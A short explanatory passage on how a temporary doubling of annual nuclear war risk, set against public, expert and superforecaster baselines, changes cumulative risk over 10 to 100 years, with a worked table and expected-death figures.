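*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

The example below uses a baseline risk of 0.5% a year, which matches the public's median. This is about twice the experts' figure and ten times the superforecasters', though all three groups estimated only the risk of catastrophes that kill more than 10 million people. In the example, new technology doubles the risk to 1% for the first ten years, after which it returns to 0.5%.

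| Period | Risk with no change | Risk if doubled for the first ten years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.7 points |
| 25 years | 11.8% | 16.1% | 4.3 points |
| 50 years | 22.2% | 26.0% | 3.8 points |
| 100 years | 39.4% | 42.4% | 3.0 points |

If a war would kill 100 million people, the extra 4.7 percentage points of risk in the first decade amount to 4.7 million expected deaths. The difference shrinks over longer periods because war might have broken out later even without the added risk.

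How much a doubling of annual risk adds depends on the baseline. Ten years of doubled risk would add about 2.4 percentage points if the baseline is the experts' 0.24%, but only half a point if it is the superforecasters' 0.05%.

Waiting to see whether a war occurs could not confirm the doubling either, because the chance of a decade without nuclear war would be about 90% if the risk had doubled and 95% if it had not.

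A dangerous decade could still be worth it if the technology made later decades safer. If the yearly risk doubled from 0.5% to 1% for ten years and then fell to 0.25% for the next 20, the total risk over 30 years would be 14%, the same as if the yearly risk had stayed at 0.5%.
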